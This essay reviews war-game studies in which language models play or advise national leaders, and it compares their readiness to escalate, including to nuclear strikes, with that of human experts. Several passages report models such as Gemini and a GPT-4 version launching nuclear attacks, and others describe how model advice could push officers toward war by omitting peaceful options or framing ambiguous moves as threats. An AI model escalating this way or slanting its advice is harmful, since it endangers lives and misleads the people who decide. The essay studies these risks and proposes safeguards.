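League and Dawson's players used nuclear weapons without a menu of actions, so a menu isn't necessary for nuclear use. It doesn't always lead to nuclear use either, since GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never chose the nuclear strike on their menu in Rivera's games. The players' aims seem to matter more, though only a few runs support this.

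Payne's rules also rewarded force, so escalating was partly just good play. After each turn, territory moved towards whichever side had escalated further, in proportion to the gap between them, and a large enough lead won the game. Threats against cities moved little territory until one side had used a nuclear weapon. The models did not see the numbers behind the actions, but they could see the results of earlier turns. One scenario included the warning "Failure to act preemptively means certain destruction". GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models, largely because it held back.

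But the game can't explain why different models behave differently under the same rules. In Payne's scenario about an alliance, Claude and Gemini escalated until one of them threatened the other's cities. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played the same scenario for 40 turns and never went beyond announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration. Rivera's comparison is even stronger evidence, because the two versions of GPT-4 had presumably learned from much the same text. The version with further training never used nuclear weapons. The other did, but it was also worse at following instructions, so some of its strikes may have been mostly noise.

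The most likely explanation combines all of these. The training text makes arguments for force easy for a model to produce, later training suppresses them to a degree that varies by company, and the aims and deadlines in the instructions determine how much pressure toward force that later training has to counter. League and Dawson propose testing this with one frozen model and one scenario, while varying the aims and the menu of options separately. They think a few hundred runs would suffice, which is few enough for an army to repeat the test on every model it considers buying.

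### Playing a leader and advising one

Payne's models played leaders. Their instructions gave them a biography, a temperament and a reputation to protect, and one leader was supposed to be dramatic and unpredictable. A staff officer asking a model for options would leave out most of these details. A real leader can also refuse a model's advice, for reasons that a model in a game doesn't have, such as a family living in the capital.

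A model that launches missiles when playing "Premier Beta" won't necessarily advise a real commander to do the same. Scale AI's questions are a better guide because the models there advise a country. The resulting rates, 8 to 23 percent, are less dramatic than Payne's headline. Lamparth's game is also about advice, but its models were imitating a team of human advisers rather than giving their own advice.

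Games that give models an objective may be more realistic in that respect than their critics suggest, because an army nearly always gives its staff one. League and Dawson's models stayed out of war when nobody gave them an objective, but "Settle the border dispute on our terms" is close to an ordinary military order. If objectives are what make models escalate, a planning assistant will receive instructions every day that could lead it to escalate.

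Advice can also push towards war without recommending it. A model might offer three plans, all of them strikes, and leave out the option of calling the other side. It might describe an ambiguous troop movement as preparation for an attack. Automation bias makes a tired officer more likely to accept either. Counting how often a model chooses a nuclear option will miss both problems. Armies most need to know how a model's advice affects decisions, but none of these experiments gave that advice to a real decision-maker and recorded what the person then did.

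### What people do in the same games

The claim that models are too ready to use force needs a comparison with people, and only Lamparth and colleagues provide one. Their human experts were often aggressive. Teams that had been aggressive in the first move were aggressive again in the second 94 percent of the time, and teams that had first tried to calm things down turned aggressive 65 percent of the time. The three models turned aggressive after a calming first move between 73 and 86 percent of the time, with wide margins of error.

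The models' aggressiveness also depended on how they reached their answers. When GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 named their actions directly, they were less aggressive than the experts. When the models first wrote out a discussion between the members of a team, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were about as aggressive as the experts, and GPT-4o was more aggressive than the experts. Payne describes this study as finding models significantly more aggressive than people, which overstates the results. The game also had no nuclear option, so it can't show whether experts would have used nuclear weapons less often than Payne's models did.

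Human war games are also flawed evidence. League and Dawson note that players lean towards action in a way that real leaders do not, perhaps because they came to play a game. Panda and Reddie have seen signs that players are also more willing to use nuclear weapons than real governments. Real crises are the best comparison, but there have been few of them, and Payne points out that luck may have helped keep them from going nuclear.

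One study suggests that the risk of nuclear escalation may rise at a similar point in AI simulations and in exercises with human players. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, by Leo Keay, describes hundreds of simulated runs of future wars, including one between America and China over Taiwan. Nuclear weapons tended to appear when a side was about to lose the conventional war in that region, before its survival was at stake. Keay reached a similar conclusion from exercises with human players, but the match is weaker evidence because he had given the model lessons from earlier war games.

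On present evidence, general systems can lead to war in a way that detectors can't, by recommending force. It is not known whether they do so more often than the human advisers they would assist, because nobody has compared current models with experts on the same questions.

### Finding a way out

A general model could also make war less likely by suggesting ways out of a crisis that a frightened staff had missed. After a mistaken strike across a border, it could search past crises for similar accidents and draft an apology that admits the mistake without conceding territory. It could also list what the other government would need in order to stop without humiliation. A narrow tool can do little of this, because nobody can specify in advance how a crisis could be resolved.

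There is some evidence that models can find ways out of a crisis. League and Dawson's players did so twice when their aims allowed it. In Keay's simulations, nuclear use usually stayed limited, and the most common endings were stalemates, pauses and bargaining after severe damage. Keay had made the model weigh escalation against restraint before each decision, which resembles the instruction that worked for Elbaum and Panter. Keay wants such systems to map many possible paths through a crisis, including how it could end, but does not expect them to predict which path it will take.

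One of Payne's scenarios resembles Petrov's problem. Intelligence reports say that the enemy is about to launch a nuclear attack and that whoever strikes first will probably survive. Claude wrote that confidence in the intelligence was only moderate, and that acting on bad information "could trigger the very nuclear exchange I'm trying to prevent". It began by pulling its forces back, although it later escalated and won. In another game with the same scenario, Gemini launched an all-out nuclear attack on the fourth turn, after its opponent had announced a final nuclear warning three turns in a row. A general model can therefore question a warning, as Petrov did, or attack anyway, and an army would have to test a model before buying it to find out which it does.

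Staffs could make commanders more likely to doubt a model's advice. They could require every set of options to include one that reduces the fighting, and have the model describe how the enemy would see each option. They could also put the question to two models and show the commander both answers, particularly when they differ. These steps would take a few minutes and would help with human advisers too.

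A way out of a crisis works only if the other government accepts it, and any prediction a model makes about that is a guess. Finding out usually takes messages and time. By Payne's count, President Kennedy's advisers held 43 hours of recorded meetings during the Cuban missile crisis. A model might have produced ten ways out in the first minute, but the advisers would still have needed most of those hours to work out which one Moscow would accept.
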